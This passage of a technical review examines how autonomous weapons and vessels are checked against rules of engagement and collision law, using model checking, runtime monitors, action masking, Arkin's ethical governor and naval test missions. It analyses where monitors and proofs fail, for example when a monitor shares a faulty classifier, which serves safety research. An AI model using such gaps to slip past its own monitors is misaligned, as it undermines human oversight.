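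The 2017 position paper by Brutzman and colleagues goes further and claims that validation gives robot orders "the same level of ethical rigor" as orders between humans. This overstates what the software checks. An officer reviewing an order reads the constraints and would question one that told a vehicle to approach every ship. A reasoner using version 3.1 tests how goals, constraints and vehicles are linked. Version 3.1 has no class for protected objects and does not require a mission to have any constraints, so orders to attack the hospital ship Alba would pass if they had a valid sequence of goals.

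## Proofs that decision software obeys the encoded rules

Even if checks using the Mission Execution Ontology found every flaw in a set of orders, the vehicle's software might still fail to follow them. Testers can run the program thousands of times without triggering the one sequence of events that makes it break a rule. Model checking instead examines every state that a model of the software can reach.

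### A weapon controller with six states

Suppose a patrol boat's controller has three modes (searching, ready and firing), and an officer ashore can give or withdraw authorisation to fire. Each combination of mode and authorisation is a state, so there are six. The controller starts in "searching, not authorised", and the table lists its transitions, the steps from one state to another.

| Who acts | When | What changes |
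|---|---|---|
| Officer | While the controller is searching or ready | The officer gives or withdraws authorisation |
| Controller | Searching, authorised | It becomes ready |
| Controller | Ready | It fires |
| Controller | Firing | It goes back to searching |

Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The rule that the boat never fires without authorisation becomes

G(firing → authorised)

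where G means "always". Other common operators are X ("in the next state"), F ("at some point from now on") and U ("until").

The model checker begins with the starting state, adds every state one transition away, then every state one transition from those, and stops when it finds nothing new. Here it finds a state that breaks the formula, and returns the path to that state as a counterexample:

1. Searching, not authorised
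2. Searching, authorised
3. Ready, authorised
4. Ready, not authorised
5. Firing, not authorised

The controller checks for authorisation before it gets ready but not again before it fires. A tester could easily miss this fault, because it shows only if the officer withdraws authorisation in the short interval between the controller getting ready and firing. If the programmer changes the third row so that the controller fires only when it is ready and authorised, the checker reaches five states and none of them breaks the formula, which proves the rule for this model.

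The controller can repeat its cycle forever, so nobody could rehearse every sequence of events the way an officer can for a small mission. A model checker can handle the loops because it only has to visit the controller's six states. But the number of combinations grows quickly, as it does with the conditions of Article 13, and 20 yes-or-no facts can produce about a million states.

A controller that never fires also satisfies the formula. Designers therefore check that useful behaviour remains possible, for example with EF(firing), which means at least one run reaches a state where the boat fires.

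### Unmanned aircraft that rank their plans

The use of model checking on ethical choices began with civil unmanned aircraft. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) describes an agent that makes an aircraft's high-level decisions, written in the researchers' own language, Ethan. The agent has beliefs (stored information that may be wrong), goals, and plans supplied by a programmer. These plans comply with the Rules of the Air, the traffic rules for pilots. When they run out or fail, the agent requests new ones from a separate planner, which labels each new plan with the ethical concerns it might violate.

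Every concern has a rank, and a higher rank means a more serious violation. The agent compares plans by the most serious concern each one violates, then by the next most serious, and so on. In one scenario, an aircraft is low on fuel and has no safe landing site.

| Where to land | Ranks of the concerns violated |
|---|---|
| Field with people | 5, 2 |
| Field with power lines | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| Empty public road | 4, 2 |

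The field with people is the worst option because it raises a concern of rank 5. The road and the power lines tie at rank 4, but the power lines also raise a concern of rank 3, so the agent chooses the road. The ranking ignores how likely or how severe a violation is, so a slight risk of hitting one person counts the same as a near certainty of hitting ten.

Dennis and colleagues ran the model checker on a different scenario, in which another aircraft flies head-on at the drone and may appear or disappear at any moment. The drone first turns right, as the Rules of the Air require. If that fails, the planner offers three plans: turning left, which breaks the right-turn rule; returning to base, which risks hitting an aircraft; and an emergency landing, which risks hitting an aircraft or something on the ground and breaks a rule against flying below 500 feet. The researchers proved four properties,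 one for each concern. The property for hitting an aircraft, with simpler names, is

G(B violates(aircraft) → B othersViolate(aircraft))

where B means "the agent believes". If the agent chooses a plan that it believes risks hitting an aircraft, it must also believe that every untried plan carries this risk. The other properties require every untried plan to violate some concern from a list of those at least as serious. Each proof took 21 to 25 seconds and explored 54 states.

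These four properties do not guarantee that the agent always picks the least unethical plan. If it made the emergency landing before trying to return to base, it would go against the ranking, since both plans risk hitting an aircraft and the landing violates two further concerns. All four properties would still hold, because the untried plan risks hitting an aircraft, a concern on every list. Dennis and colleagues note that further properties of the same kind can rule out such cases, but a regulator told only that the aircraft was "proved ethical" would not know whether anyone had checked them.

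The ranks can also be wrong. In a scenario where the drone's brakes fail on a runway, the paper's text gives damage to the drone rank 1 and a collision with a manned aircraft rank 4, and the drone turns off the runway into the lights. The program printed beside it reverses the ranks, so a drone running it would carry straight on into the manned aircraft. This is probably a slip in the printed listing, but if the researchers had derived the properties from the program's ranks, the proof would have succeeded for the reversed version too. Properties written independently of the program, from the intended order, would have failed and exposed the mistake.

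It is unclear how well the method scales. Nallur reports that verifying four properties took four days in a 2016 journal study by the group that developed the method. Dennis and colleagues also assume that the designer knows every context in advance and that the aircraft is in only one at a time. If two contexts overlap, such as landing and avoiding an intruder, the rankings for those contexts may not determine which of two concerns is worse.

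They also limit the work to civilian flying, where choosing the least bad plan makes sense because an aircraft without fuel has to come down somewhere. A weapon can usually hold fire, and the ban on attacking the hospital ship Alba still applies even if every other plan is worse. A military version would therefore need some absolute prohibitions and the option to hold fire.

### A house that would not evacuate

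A program can apply its ethical theory correctly and still do something absurd. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a smart-home program that used the principle of double effect, which forbids using a harmful effect as the means to a good one. They assigned a value of −1 to the lights being on, because lights use electricity, and +10 to people being safe. When a fire broke out at night in the model, people needed light to find their way out. The program ruled out the evacuation because turning on the lights counted as a harmful means to their escape.

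Dennis and Fisher argue that approval by the people affected is not enough, because anyone reviewing the values would probably have approved them all. They recommend proving two kinds of property: that the program applies its theory correctly, and that it does the right thing in particular scenarios, such as evacuating in any fire, by day or night. Checking the second kind would also have revealed the fault in the targeting device that rejected a lawful night bombing because a banned weapon scored better, if the designers had required the device to find a lawful attack whenever one existed.

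A scenario check still depends on people agreeing on the right answer. The smart home's developers could not at first agree on how to repair it. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a side effect of the lights, and no longer as a means of escape.

### What followed

The same group later verified a robot that steps in when a person walks towards danger. They used Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as the test rules because their order of priority is clear. The researchers gave the robot's decision program every combination of rankings for two or three possible tasks and proved, for instance, that it chose a task that broke the third law only if every alternative broke the first or second.

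In *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions* (2025), Ghosh and Smith adapt the aircraft work to a drone that taxis past obstacles and takes off. They label each action obligatory, permissible or forbidden, delete the transitions that involve a forbidden action, and then use a model checker to test, for example, whether some route leads to take-off. With 3 to 40 obstacles, each check took between 41 and 116 milliseconds.

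This is much faster than four days, but the problem is easier. Because Ghosh and Smith remove the forbidden actions beforehand, the checker can show that a permitted route exists, but not that the drone's flight software would follow it. None of their six test questions covers whether a forbidden action can occur. Each new obstacle also seems to add one step to the route instead of multiplying the combinations, so the steady run times are weak evidence of how long checks would take for crowded airports.

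Other work has moved away from vehicles. *Formal Raising* (2026) proposes verifying ethical properties throughout an AI system's development, whereas Dennis and colleagues verified only the system's choice of plan. It also describes Priya and Rao's deontic temporal logic, which they evaluated using automated theorem proving on loan prediction and on COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will reoffend.

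### Monitoring a system while it runs

A proof covers every run of a model before launch, while a runtime monitor follows one run of the real system. On the patrol boat, a monitor would read the controller's messages and check them against G(firing → authorised). It could catch a fault that the model left out, such as a corrupted message. It can detect that the boat has broken the rule, but it cannot confirm that the boat will always obey it, because a breach could still happen later. If the rule is that the boat must eventually report each attack, the monitor cannot detect a breach either, because the report may still come, so the rule needs a deadline before anyone can monitor it.

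Reporting an unauthorised launch afterwards helps investigators but does not protect the target. To prevent a breach, the monitor must either block the command before it reaches the launcher, as an ethical governor does, or predict the breach early enough to act. Signal temporal logic helps with prediction because it measures how far a system is from breaking a rule. If the boat must stay at least 1,000 metres from other ships and the nearest is 1,400 metres away, the margin is 400 metres, and the monitor might intervene when this falls to 200.

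To intervene, the monitor also needs a safe alternative action. Holding fire is usually safe, but stopping a ship's engines in a shipping lane could cause the collision the monitor is meant to prevent.

### The collision regulations in temporal logic

Researchers have gone furthest in proving compliance with the Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGS). When two power-driven vessels cross, the one with the other on its right must give way, and the vessel on the right must keep its course and speed. When they meet head-on, both must turn right. An overtaking vessel must give way to the one ahead.

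Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Staying on Spec*, define a head-on encounter by three conditions: the other vessel is in a sector ahead, it is pointing towards one's own vessel, and there is a risk of collision. A manoeuvre becomes necessary if all three persist:

G[1.0, 2.5](inSector ∧ facing ∧ collisionRisk)

The numbers mean that the conditions must hold throughout the interval from 1.0 to 2.5 seconds ahead. The interval is this short because the researchers tested the formula on model vessels 1 and 2.6 metres long. The duty to give way adds the required change of course. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) uses the same structure for the crossing, overtaking and head-on rules and varies mainly the numbers.

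Some of these numbers come from the law and others from the encoder. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020), a paper on road traffic, distinguishes writing a rule's structure in logic (codification) from choosing exact meanings for its terms (concretization). COLREGS sets the boundary between crossing and overtaking at 22.5 degrees behind the beam, or 112.5 degrees from the bow. For head-on encounters it refers only to "nearly reciprocal courses", so Dietrich and colleagues' limit of 10 degrees either side of the bow is an interpretation. Under that limit, a vessel approaching at 11 degrees counts as crossing, so only one of the two vessels has to turn.

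Krasowski and Althoff (2024) make the strongest claim of compliance, in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, to train a simulated vessel to reach a destination. Before each decision, a verified layer identifies the actions that comply with the formal rules and removes the others, a technique called action masking. If a ship approaches from the right, for example, the layer might leave only four possible manoeuvres, and the learned component would choose the one with the highest expected reward. The researchers proved that the layer's control logic satisfies the formal rules.

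If the other ship fails to give way and a collision becomes likely, an emergency controller takes over. The program detects this danger by calculating every position the other ship could reach, given limits on its speed and acceleration.

Krasowski and Althoff tested the vessel in critical encounters, some built by hand and others taken from recorded traffic. It always obeyed the formal rules, never collided and usually reached its destination. Vessels trained without the verified layer, including one whose training took the rules into account, often broke the rules and collided. This is good evidence that enforcing the rules works better than rewarding a program for following them, although all the encounters were simulated.

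COLREGS is hardest to formalise when more than two vessels meet. If ship A approaches from the right and ship B from the left, the autonomous vessel must give way to A and keep its course and speed for B, and it cannot do both. Krasowski and Althoff find that the regulations do not adequately settle such conflicts, so they consider only two vessels. In earlier work, Krasowski's group called on regulators to resolve this inconsistency in the law before autonomous vessels enter commercial use.

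The study's formal rules also omit the duty to keep a safe speed. The study treats this duty as automatically satisfied because the model limits the vessel's speed, but a speed within that limit may still be unsafe in fog. The study also leaves out traffic separation zones, fixed obstacles and sailing vessels. These gaps would matter to a navy sending a drone through a busy strait.

### Testing the claim "proved compliant"

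When a maker says that a vessel is "proved compliant with COLREGS", the proof shows only that a model of the software satisfies certain formulas if its inputs are correct. Salem and colleagues point out that specifying a vehicle's behaviour always involves assumptions and trade-offs, so a vehicle that fully meets its specification may still be unsafe.

One such assumption in the patrol boat's model is that the officer cannot withdraw authorisation while the boat is firing. On a real boat, the withdrawal might arrive in the half second between the last check and the launch, and the proof does not cover this case. Dennis and colleagues narrow the gap between model and program by running their checker on the agent's own code. However, the planner and the intruder are still models, and the researchers had to add beliefs to the agent solely to state the properties being checked, which they call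 undesirable because such additions can affect how the program runs.

A system can monitor the proof's assumptions as well as the rules. Suppose a vessel's software assumes that no other ship exceeds 15 metres a second, about 29 knots. A smuggler's speedboat doing 25 metres a second could be 600 metres outside the predicted area after one minute. A monitor can compare measured speeds with the assumed limit and, if a ship exceeds it, warn the crew that the proof no longer applies. The vessel then needs a fallback that does not rely on the same assumption, such as slowing down and handing control to a person.

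Learned components raise a further problem because present methods may be unable to formally verify them, as Dennis and Fisher accept. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) therefore recommends leaving high-level decisions to symbolic components, which a model checker can verify directly. Action masking is less restrictive because it lets the learned component choose, but only from actions that comply with the rules. If the masking layer works and its inputs are correct, the component cannot break an encoded rule, however badly it has learned, but it can still cause harm that the rules don't cover.

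Systems that learn rules from users are harder to verify, because a proof made before launch covers only the rules the system had then. Dennis and Fisher suggest storing learned rules in symbolic form, so that the system can verify itself again against standard scenarios and warn people if a user's preferences conflict with ordinary ethics.

All these methods can fail if their inputs are false. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes the aircraft result as a proof that the agent never executes a plan "that it knows is 'unethical'" unless it has no ethical plan. This does not rule out an attack on the hospital ship Alba by an agent whose classifier mistakes the ship for a troop transport. A monitor that uses the same classifier will not detect the violation. Krasowski and Althoff avoid this problem by assuming that their vessel receives the other ship's position, course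 and speed without measurement error.

Dietrich and colleagues partly address this problem with statistical bounds on the other vessel's motion. They measured how waves disturbed a vessel, took the largest disturbances observed as limits, and simulated many journeys within those limits. From these they calculated an area that, with a stated confidence, contains at least a stated share of the vessel's possible movements. The monitor calculates the smallest and largest margins in that area. If one is positive and the other negative, the monitor cannot yet determine whether there is an encounter. The method detected risk better than existing measures in simulation and in a wave tank, but its guarantee does not cover waves larger than those in the data.

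The perception system's error rate has to be bounded separately, through testing. Suppose a classifier correctly recognises hospital ships in 300 independent test encounters. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of making no errors would be about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰), so testers can be roughly 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. If the encoded rule is faithful and the software is verified, the same bound applies to the chance of attacking a hospital ship by mistake in any one encounter. At exactly 1%, the chance of at least one mistake in 100 independent encounters would be about 63%. The bound holds only for conditions like those in the test, and 300 frames of one ship on a clear afternoon are not 300 independent encounters.

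## Simulated missions and sea trials

A simulation or sea trial runs the program on a particular mission and records what it does, whereas a proof covers a model of the software and a classifier test covers only perception. Running the program can reveal faults that the model left out, but only in the situations that someone chose to run.

### How the ethical governor decides

In *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009) describe the first detailed prototype of an ethical governor, which they tried on a simulated armed drone. The governor sits between the program that proposes actions and the controls that carry them out. It can allow a proposed attack, change the weapon or the aim, or replace the attack with something harmless, but it never proposes an attack itself.

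The governor stores each rule as a record. The rule on cultural property looks like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Brief description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | The ban on attacking cultural property, such as buildings dedicated to religion, art or science |
| Activity | Active |
| Logical form | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

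Software reads the logical form, and the descriptions show an operator why the governor blocked an attack. "Discriminated" means the drone has identified the target with enough certainty. The design stores rules from the law of armed conflict in a long-term memory, where nobody can change them without a special two-key permission. Rules of engagement, which change with policy, go into a short-term memory that staff can rewrite for each mission.

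When the drone proposes an attack, the governor turns sensor data, mission boundaries and outside intelligence into statements such as "the target is within a kill zone" (an area where the mission allows attacks). Someone must already have authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and military necessity must exist. The governor then applies four tests in order.

1. The drone has identified the target with enough certainty.
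2. Every active prohibition is false.
3. At least one active obligation to use force is true.
4. A search finds a weapon and a release position whose expected harm is acceptable.

If any test fails, the drone holds fire. When a prohibition blocks the attack because the enemy soldiers have surrendered or are wounded, the governor sends friendly forces a request to take them prisoner. The governor rebuilds its statements each time the drone proposes an attack, so the drone is less likely to act on an outdated check.

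The third test forbids the drone to fire when the rules don't address an attack, as Cole and colleagues recommend for human commanders. But rules of engagement often authorise force and leave the commander to decide whether to use it, and the test removes that discretion. The governor blocks any attack that the rules permit but do not require, so an encoder who wants the drone to be able to attack convoys has to write that it must attack them. The prototype contains the rule "Enemy convoys must be engaged."

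### Searching for a weapon and an aiming point

The fourth test starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. The governor checks every release position that would destroy it, discards those that break a prohibition, and estimates the harm from the rest, counting casualties and damage to buildings. It keeps the position with the least harm. If that harm is too great for the target's importance, or no position is lawful, the governor repeats the process with a less effective weapon. If no weapon passes, it blocks the attack.

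Arkin and colleagues invented the figures for the weapons. Against a convoy of two to four vehicles, they used these:

| Weapon | Chance of destroying the target | Radius for enemy casualties | Radius for civilian casualties | Radius for damage to buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12, a 500-pound bomb | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

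They also invented a scale of military necessity from 1 to 5. The governor allows no collateral damage at level 1, low damage at level 2, medium damage at levels 3 and 4, and high damage at level 5. There is no damage category above high, so the governor sets no limit for a top-priority target. Under the law, however, harm can be excessive no matter how important the target is.

The search order also affects the choice of weapon, because the governor compares release positions for one weapon at a time and stops at the first weapon that gives an acceptable result. Suppose the bomb would probably kill one civilian and a missile would kill none. At level 2 the governor selects the bomb without evaluating the missile. A single missile is less likely to destroy the target, but if each shot has an independent 20% chance, four missiles have a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴). A commander might reasonably prefer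 either option, but should at least compare them, because Protocol I requires attackers to take feasible precautions in choosing their weapons.

### The funeral and the convoy

In both published scenarios, a drone carrying four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs flies a set route over two kill zones. The targets have a necessity of 2. To test the governor, Arkin and colleagues made the rest of the software propose an attack on every enemy it identified.

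In the first scenario, enemy soldiers are attending a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone. The drone proposes an attack. The governor records that the target is in the kill zone, that the drone has identified it, and that it is near a cultural landmark. The last two facts trigger the cultural property rule, so the governor blocks the attack and reports that rule as the reason.

This result is cautious, but the formula differs from the law it encodes, which protects cultural property from attack. The formula protects anyone standing near the property, and only while they stay there. If the soldiers walked out of the gate but remained in the kill zone, the prohibition would become false the next time the drone proposed an attack.

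In the second scenario, an enemy convoy has stopped close to a hospital on its west side, with a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. This time no prohibition blocks the attack outright. The governor rules out any release position whose blast would damage the hospital. It also rules out damage to the apartment building, because this level of necessity allows only limited harm. It then finds a position for a GBU-12 that leaves both buildings standing but may kill the people in the taxi, and it permits the attack.

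The rules therefore protect an enemy beside a cemetery but not one beside a hospital. If the hospital rule had the same form as the cemetery rule, with "medical facility" in place of "cultural landmark", the governor would have spared the convoy and the taxi. Either rule is defensible, but the difference comes from how someone wrote the two conditions, and there is no legal reason to protect soldiers near a cemetery more strictly than soldiers near a hospital.

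Suppose the hospital stands 400 feet from the convoy. A bomb aimed at the convoy would damage the hospital, so the governor might shift the aim 200 feet east. The hospital would then be 600 feet from the explosion, outside the 500-foot radius for damage to buildings, and the convoy would still be well within the radius for enemy casualties. But the patients would be far inside the 2,000-foot radius for civilian casualties. Arkin and colleagues mention only the taxi's occupants as possible victims, which would be right here only if an undamaged building protected everyone inside it.

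The result also depends heavily on the necessity score. At level 1 the governor would have to spare the taxi, and at level 3 it could accept more deaths. Arkin and colleagues call the targets' importance "relatively low" when they set up the scenarios and "moderate" when they describe the convoy. On a five-level scale, that difference could determine whether the people in the taxi are killed.

Both scenarios assume that the drone recognises what it sees. The design gives each identification a certainty and compares it with a threshold set before the mission. If the certainty is too low, the drone could manoeuvre for a better view. Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that accurate recognition in war is a major assumption, though they expect it to become possible. In the simulation the taxi is "clearly identified". The two runs therefore show that the prototype conformed to its rules in two cases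 where it had correct facts.

### Four naval missions

In *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles*, Brutzman, Davis and colleagues criticised earlier work on robot ethics as either too abstract or too tied to one robot's architecture for others to repeat. The second criticism only partly applies to the governor, because engineers can attach it to different control systems. The Naval Postgraduate School group's own approach relies on orders that people and many kinds of vehicle can read, and on a person who approves lethal force.

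In their 2020 study with Raytheon, Brutzman and Blais worked out four missions for this approach. They chose the missions as unclassified stand-ins for classified ones, and each adds a difficulty to the one before it.

| Mission | What the vehicle does | Added difficulty | The person's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sailor overboard | Finds a sailor in the water and tracks them until rescue | Working close to ships and aircraft without getting in their way | Orders the vehicle to stand off, or takes manual control |
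| Lifeboat tracking | Finds a drifting lifeboat, relays messages and acts as a beacon | Long distance, with breaks in communication | Monitors the vehicle and coordinates the rescue |
| Pirate attack | Catches up with small boats chasing a merchant ship, warns them and attacks if necessary | Lethal force after a long period of restraint | Confirms who is hostile and orders any lethal force |
| Hospital ship decoy | Patrols around a group of warships | An enemy who sets out to deceive it | Confirms the identification and must permit lethal force |

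Rescue missions belong in this series because they need much of the same supervision as attacks. Even an unarmed drone can kill someone by flying into the path of a rescue helicopter. *Ethical Control Mission Diagrams* (Brutzman and McGhee, 2019) gives a decision chart for the first mission that distinguishes between failing to find the sailor, losing contact after finding them, and having a hardware or software fault. If there is a fault, the vehicle diagnoses itself, reports the problem and waits for instructions.

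In the lifeboat mission, the ship may be over the horizon, so the commander must decide beforehand what the vehicle should do if the link fails or fuel runs low. Another ship might also take over supervision partway through. The choice is harder in the pirate mission, where a vehicle short of ammunition can fight until it runs out or stay in reserve. Brutzman and Blais present this as a dilemma for the team of people and machines and do not give a single correct answer.

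It is unclear how much of this they ran. They report an interactive run of the eight-phase sailor overboard mission in either Prolog or Common Lisp. A person took part in that run, so it tested the order of the steps but not whether a drone could spot a head among waves. For the other three missions, they drew decision charts and laid out the vehicles in the group's simulator, the AUV Workbench. They claim "simulated evidence of correctness for all exemplar missions", but they also write that demonstrations "are now needed for all missions" and list showing the missions in the simulator as future work. The simulator still needed an upgrade to support the version of the order language they had used.

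On a cautious reading, the first mission had run from start to finish with human help and the others were detailed specifications, although the Naval Postgraduate School says on its project page that simulation playback of several scenarios "demonstrates these principles in action". Separately, the group rebuilt the five-goal search-and-sample mission in COMBATXXI, a combat simulation that the US Army and Marine Corps use for studies, and obtained results corresponding to those from Prolog. This suggests that the branching logic for stepping through goals does not depend on one programming language.

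### The hospital ship that transmits like a warship

In the last mission, an enemy makes a hospital ship appear to transmit a warship's electronic signals so that the patrolling robots will attack it. Brutzman and Blais compare two ways for the robots to respond, the sense-decide-act cycle common in robotics and the observe-orient-decide-act loop of John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel. Boyd's loop adds a step for working out what an observation means.

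| Step | Immediate reaction | Deliberate reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Detects a warship's signals | Detects a warship's signals |
| Orient | Has no such step | Classifies the ship as friend, foe, neutral or unknown, and checks the signals against other information |
| Decide | Counterattacks at once | Finds that it lacks human permission for lethal force |
| Act | A swarm attacks the hospital ship | Holds fire, reports the threat and searches for the real enemy |

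The first reaction ends in what Brutzman and Blais call a war crime. They add that the navy would then probably withdraw all its unmanned systems, which would give the enemy a second victory. The second reaction leaves the ship unharmed.

The case illustrates the danger of letting one sensor reading trigger an attack. It is a weak experiment because the designers wrote the outcome into each decision chart. The two versions also differ in two ways, since the deliberate one adds an identity check and a person's permission. A better test would run four versions: one with neither safeguard, one with each alone, and one with both. If the identity check alone saved the ship every time, the navy could rely on the vehicle during a break in communication, but if only the person's permission saved it, the vehicle would have to wait until contact was restored.

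Requiring human permission may also fail as a safeguard. A remote operator sees only what the vehicle transmits, so a convincing set of warship signals might mislead the operator too. The chart is based on the assumption that nobody gives permission. A simulation with real operators could measure how often they give it, and how this changes when they are tired or have ten other contacts to watch.

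Brutzman and Blais claim that the deliberate response speeds up defence as well as preventing the mistake, but they give no timings. Avoiding a pointless attack does save weapons for the real enemy. But if the signals come from a real warship 30 kilometres away, and it fires a missile travelling at 300 metres a second, the missile arrives in 100 seconds. If identification and permission take two minutes, people will die because the defenders waited.

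In October 2000, attackers in Yemen detonated a small boat full of explosives beside the destroyer USS Cole. Brutzman and Blais cite this as a case of deception and say that the rules of engagement hindered the crew's response. The hospital ship mission tests whether a robot can avoid attacking a protected ship that looks hostile, but a robot could do well in it by never firing. A second mission would reveal this by testing whether the robot can stop a hostile boat that looks harmless, as in the Cole attack.

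### Four levels of qualification

For the qualification process that they recommend, Brutzman and Blais draw four levels from the missions.

1. Basic: the vehicle can help save lives while working closely with its commander.
2. Intermediate: it can do this far from its commander.
3. Advanced: it can use lifesaving or lethal force on long missions, with restraint throughout.
4. Operational standard: it can do so where an enemy interferes or deceives, with a person confirming identifications and authorising lethal force.

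The levels would make it easy for a commander to see whether a vehicle is ready for a kind of mission. They could also discourage a navy from arming a vehicle that cannot yet follow a lifeboat. But they combine distance, duration, lethal force and deception in a single scale, and these need not increase together. A drone that never leaves sight of its ship might be excellent at detecting decoys but poor at managing a broken radio link. It would rank below level 2 despite having much of the skill that level 4 requires. Separate grades for each difficulty would describe it better.

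The scheme also sets no pass marks, such as how many sailors a vehicle must find, in what seas, or how many false alarms it may raise. Brutzman and Blais leave the tests for each class of vehicle to future work, but they propose that testers deliberately try to provoke the vehicle into breaking its constraints. Testers would also record every decision for each version of the hardware and software, so that one version's qualification would not automatically carry over to the next.

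### Phoenix and Aries at sea

The Naval Postgraduate School had tested real underwater vehicles long before it designed these missions. Phoenix, which it began building in 1990, was about six feet long and weighed 500 to 600 pounds. Its thrusters let it hover and turn in tight spaces, so researchers could first test it in a swimming pool and a test tank. A person watched these tests, and a floating cable connected the vehicle to the network. The researchers then added satellite and inertial navigation and took Phoenix into Monterey Bay in the mid-1990s.

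Phoenix carried two computers, one for the motors and sensors and the other for its Prolog program. The sea trials showed that the layered control system could run a real vehicle in open water, but the mission was a fixed series of phases with no branches for handling failures.

Aries, a vehicle about eight feet long and weighing about 1,000 pounds, replaced Phoenix in the early 2000s and was built for longer surveys. It lacked the sideways thrusters that had made tank trials practical, so the researchers tested its mission software in the AUV Workbench, which models the physics of a vehicle and the water around it. This let them use the same order language in the simulator and at sea. Aries missions branched on success or failure in simulation and in Monterey Bay, and the researchers could check every possible sequence before launch.

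Neither Phoenix nor Aries was used to test ethical constraints at sea. Brutzman and Blais write that the group recognised the need for such constraints in the early 2010s, when it was planning larger and more powerful robots, and had not built them into either vehicle. The third branch, for a threatened breach, also came later. In one simulated mission, a vehicle planned a route around forbidden areas, but a fixed area is much easier to avoid than a ship that changes course.

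The trials therefore support the claim that a vehicle can carry out a sequence of goals in real water, but they provide no evidence that it can detect an approaching yacht and leave before the yacht comes within 1,000 metres. A sea trial could test this by having a support boat approach from different directions and at different speeds while the vehicle searched. Observers would measure the closest distance each time. If the vehicle kept clear in 60 independent approaches, the testers could be about 95% confident that it fails less than 5% of the time in similar conditions (0.95⁶⁰ is about 0.05). The trial would test the sensors, the prediction of a breach and the branch together, without putting anyone in much danger.

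After the 2020 study, the group was still preparing for trials of this kind. A project summary by Brutzman and Blais describes the ideas as demonstrated in tests and simulation, "building to perform field experimentation". In a follow-on project in 2021, the two took up repeatable mission evaluation, basing it on a strategy for managing unmanned systems' data.

### How much a few scenarios can prove

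Two scenarios for the governor and four for the naval vehicles are too few to estimate how often either approach fails. A system that makes the wrong decision in one situation out of ten would still pass two randomly chosen scenarios 81% of the time (0.9²) and four 66% of the time (0.9⁴). The people who designed the software also wrote the scenarios, rather than choosing them at random, and knew the answers they wanted, so even a poor design would have had a good chance of passing.

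More scenarios by the same designers would be of limited help, because designers who forgot that an undamaged hospital can contain injured patients would probably forget it in later scenarios too. An outside team could write the scenarios after the designers had frozen the software, and military lawyers could settle the right answers before anyone ran the scenarios. Where the lawyers disagreed, the testers could record the range of acceptable answers.

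There is also no comparison with human crews, although Arkin's case for such machines depends on one. A fair test would give crews and the governor the same sensor data and the same time to decide, and the lawyers marking the decisions would not know who had made them. Testers would need to count missed lawful targets as well as unlawful attacks. They would also need to include recognition errors, because a test that gave the governor perfect facts and the crews grainy video would mostly measure the difference in information.

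Defenders of simulation can reply that no other method allows such comparisons. A navy can't put a real hospital ship in front of armed robots to see whether they attack it, and real crews may go a whole career without meeting such a case. In a simulator, testers can repeat the decoy mission a thousand times and change one detail at a time. Brutzman and Blais want to connect real hardware to the simulated sea and replay the missions when something goes wrong. This is a strong argument for using simulation to find faults. After every update, testers can rerun the old cases and see at once whether a decision has changed.

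Simulation can even test the weak assumption about perception if testers deliberately add errors. They could label the taxi as an enemy vehicle in 5% of runs, move the hospital 300 feet on the map, or delay the report of a surrender by a minute. They would then learn which errors the governor can tolerate. They would still need field data to know whether 5% is realistic and whether errors occur together, for example when fog hides both the taxi and the hospital.

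Civil shipping research has moved further in this direction. Krasowski and Althoff took some of their encounters from recorded traffic. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) uses a program to search for encounters in which the vessel breaks a rule, then trains on them. Neither the governor nor the four naval missions appear to have had a public test of this kind. DARPA's work on readiness also aims to generate scenarios by computer.

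Testing with generated scenarios is easier for collisions than for attacks, because a program can measure the distance between two ships and decide whether they collided. A program could also generate attack scenarios, with the convoy at 10,000 different distances from the hospital and anywhere from one to fifty people in the taxi's place, but someone would still have to decide in which of those cases an attack was lawful.

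## Experiments with language models that read, apply or judge the rules

A large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text, can process a rule of engagement in its original wording. Researchers use these models to translate rules into logic, to choose actions with the rules supplied as text, and to judge whether an action complied. A reviewer can correct a bad translation before anyone relies on it, but a machine may act on a bad choice within seconds, and a model that judges compliance poorly misses other systems' mistakes.

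### DARPA's attempt to automate encoding

Encoding law by hand takes a lot of skilled work. In *DAOnt*, Leyva-Sánchez, Linde and colleagues (2025) modelled the EU Data Act, which has over 50 articles, and wrote compliance checks for three of them. DARPA (2024) announced a programme to reduce this work and gave the details in a call for proposals, *Human-AI Communication for Deontic Reasoning Devops (CODORD)*.

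In CODORD, a person enters a sentence or short passage of English, and the software generates one or a few logical statements, which people then review, test and edit. The logical language must handle exceptions, represent the obligations and intentions of several agents, and allow every answer to be explained to someone with no training in logic. A conventional reasoner then answers questions from the finished statements, because DARPA considers language models too unreliable to do the reasoning for decisions that need more than 99% accuracy.

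DARPA compares each tool with encoding by hand:

| Measure | Target after 12 months | Target after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to test questions | At most three times the manual rate | No more than the manual rate |
| Share of the final logical statements that the software generated | 40% | 80% |
| Total labour, including corrections | At most twice the manual labour | No more than the manual labour |

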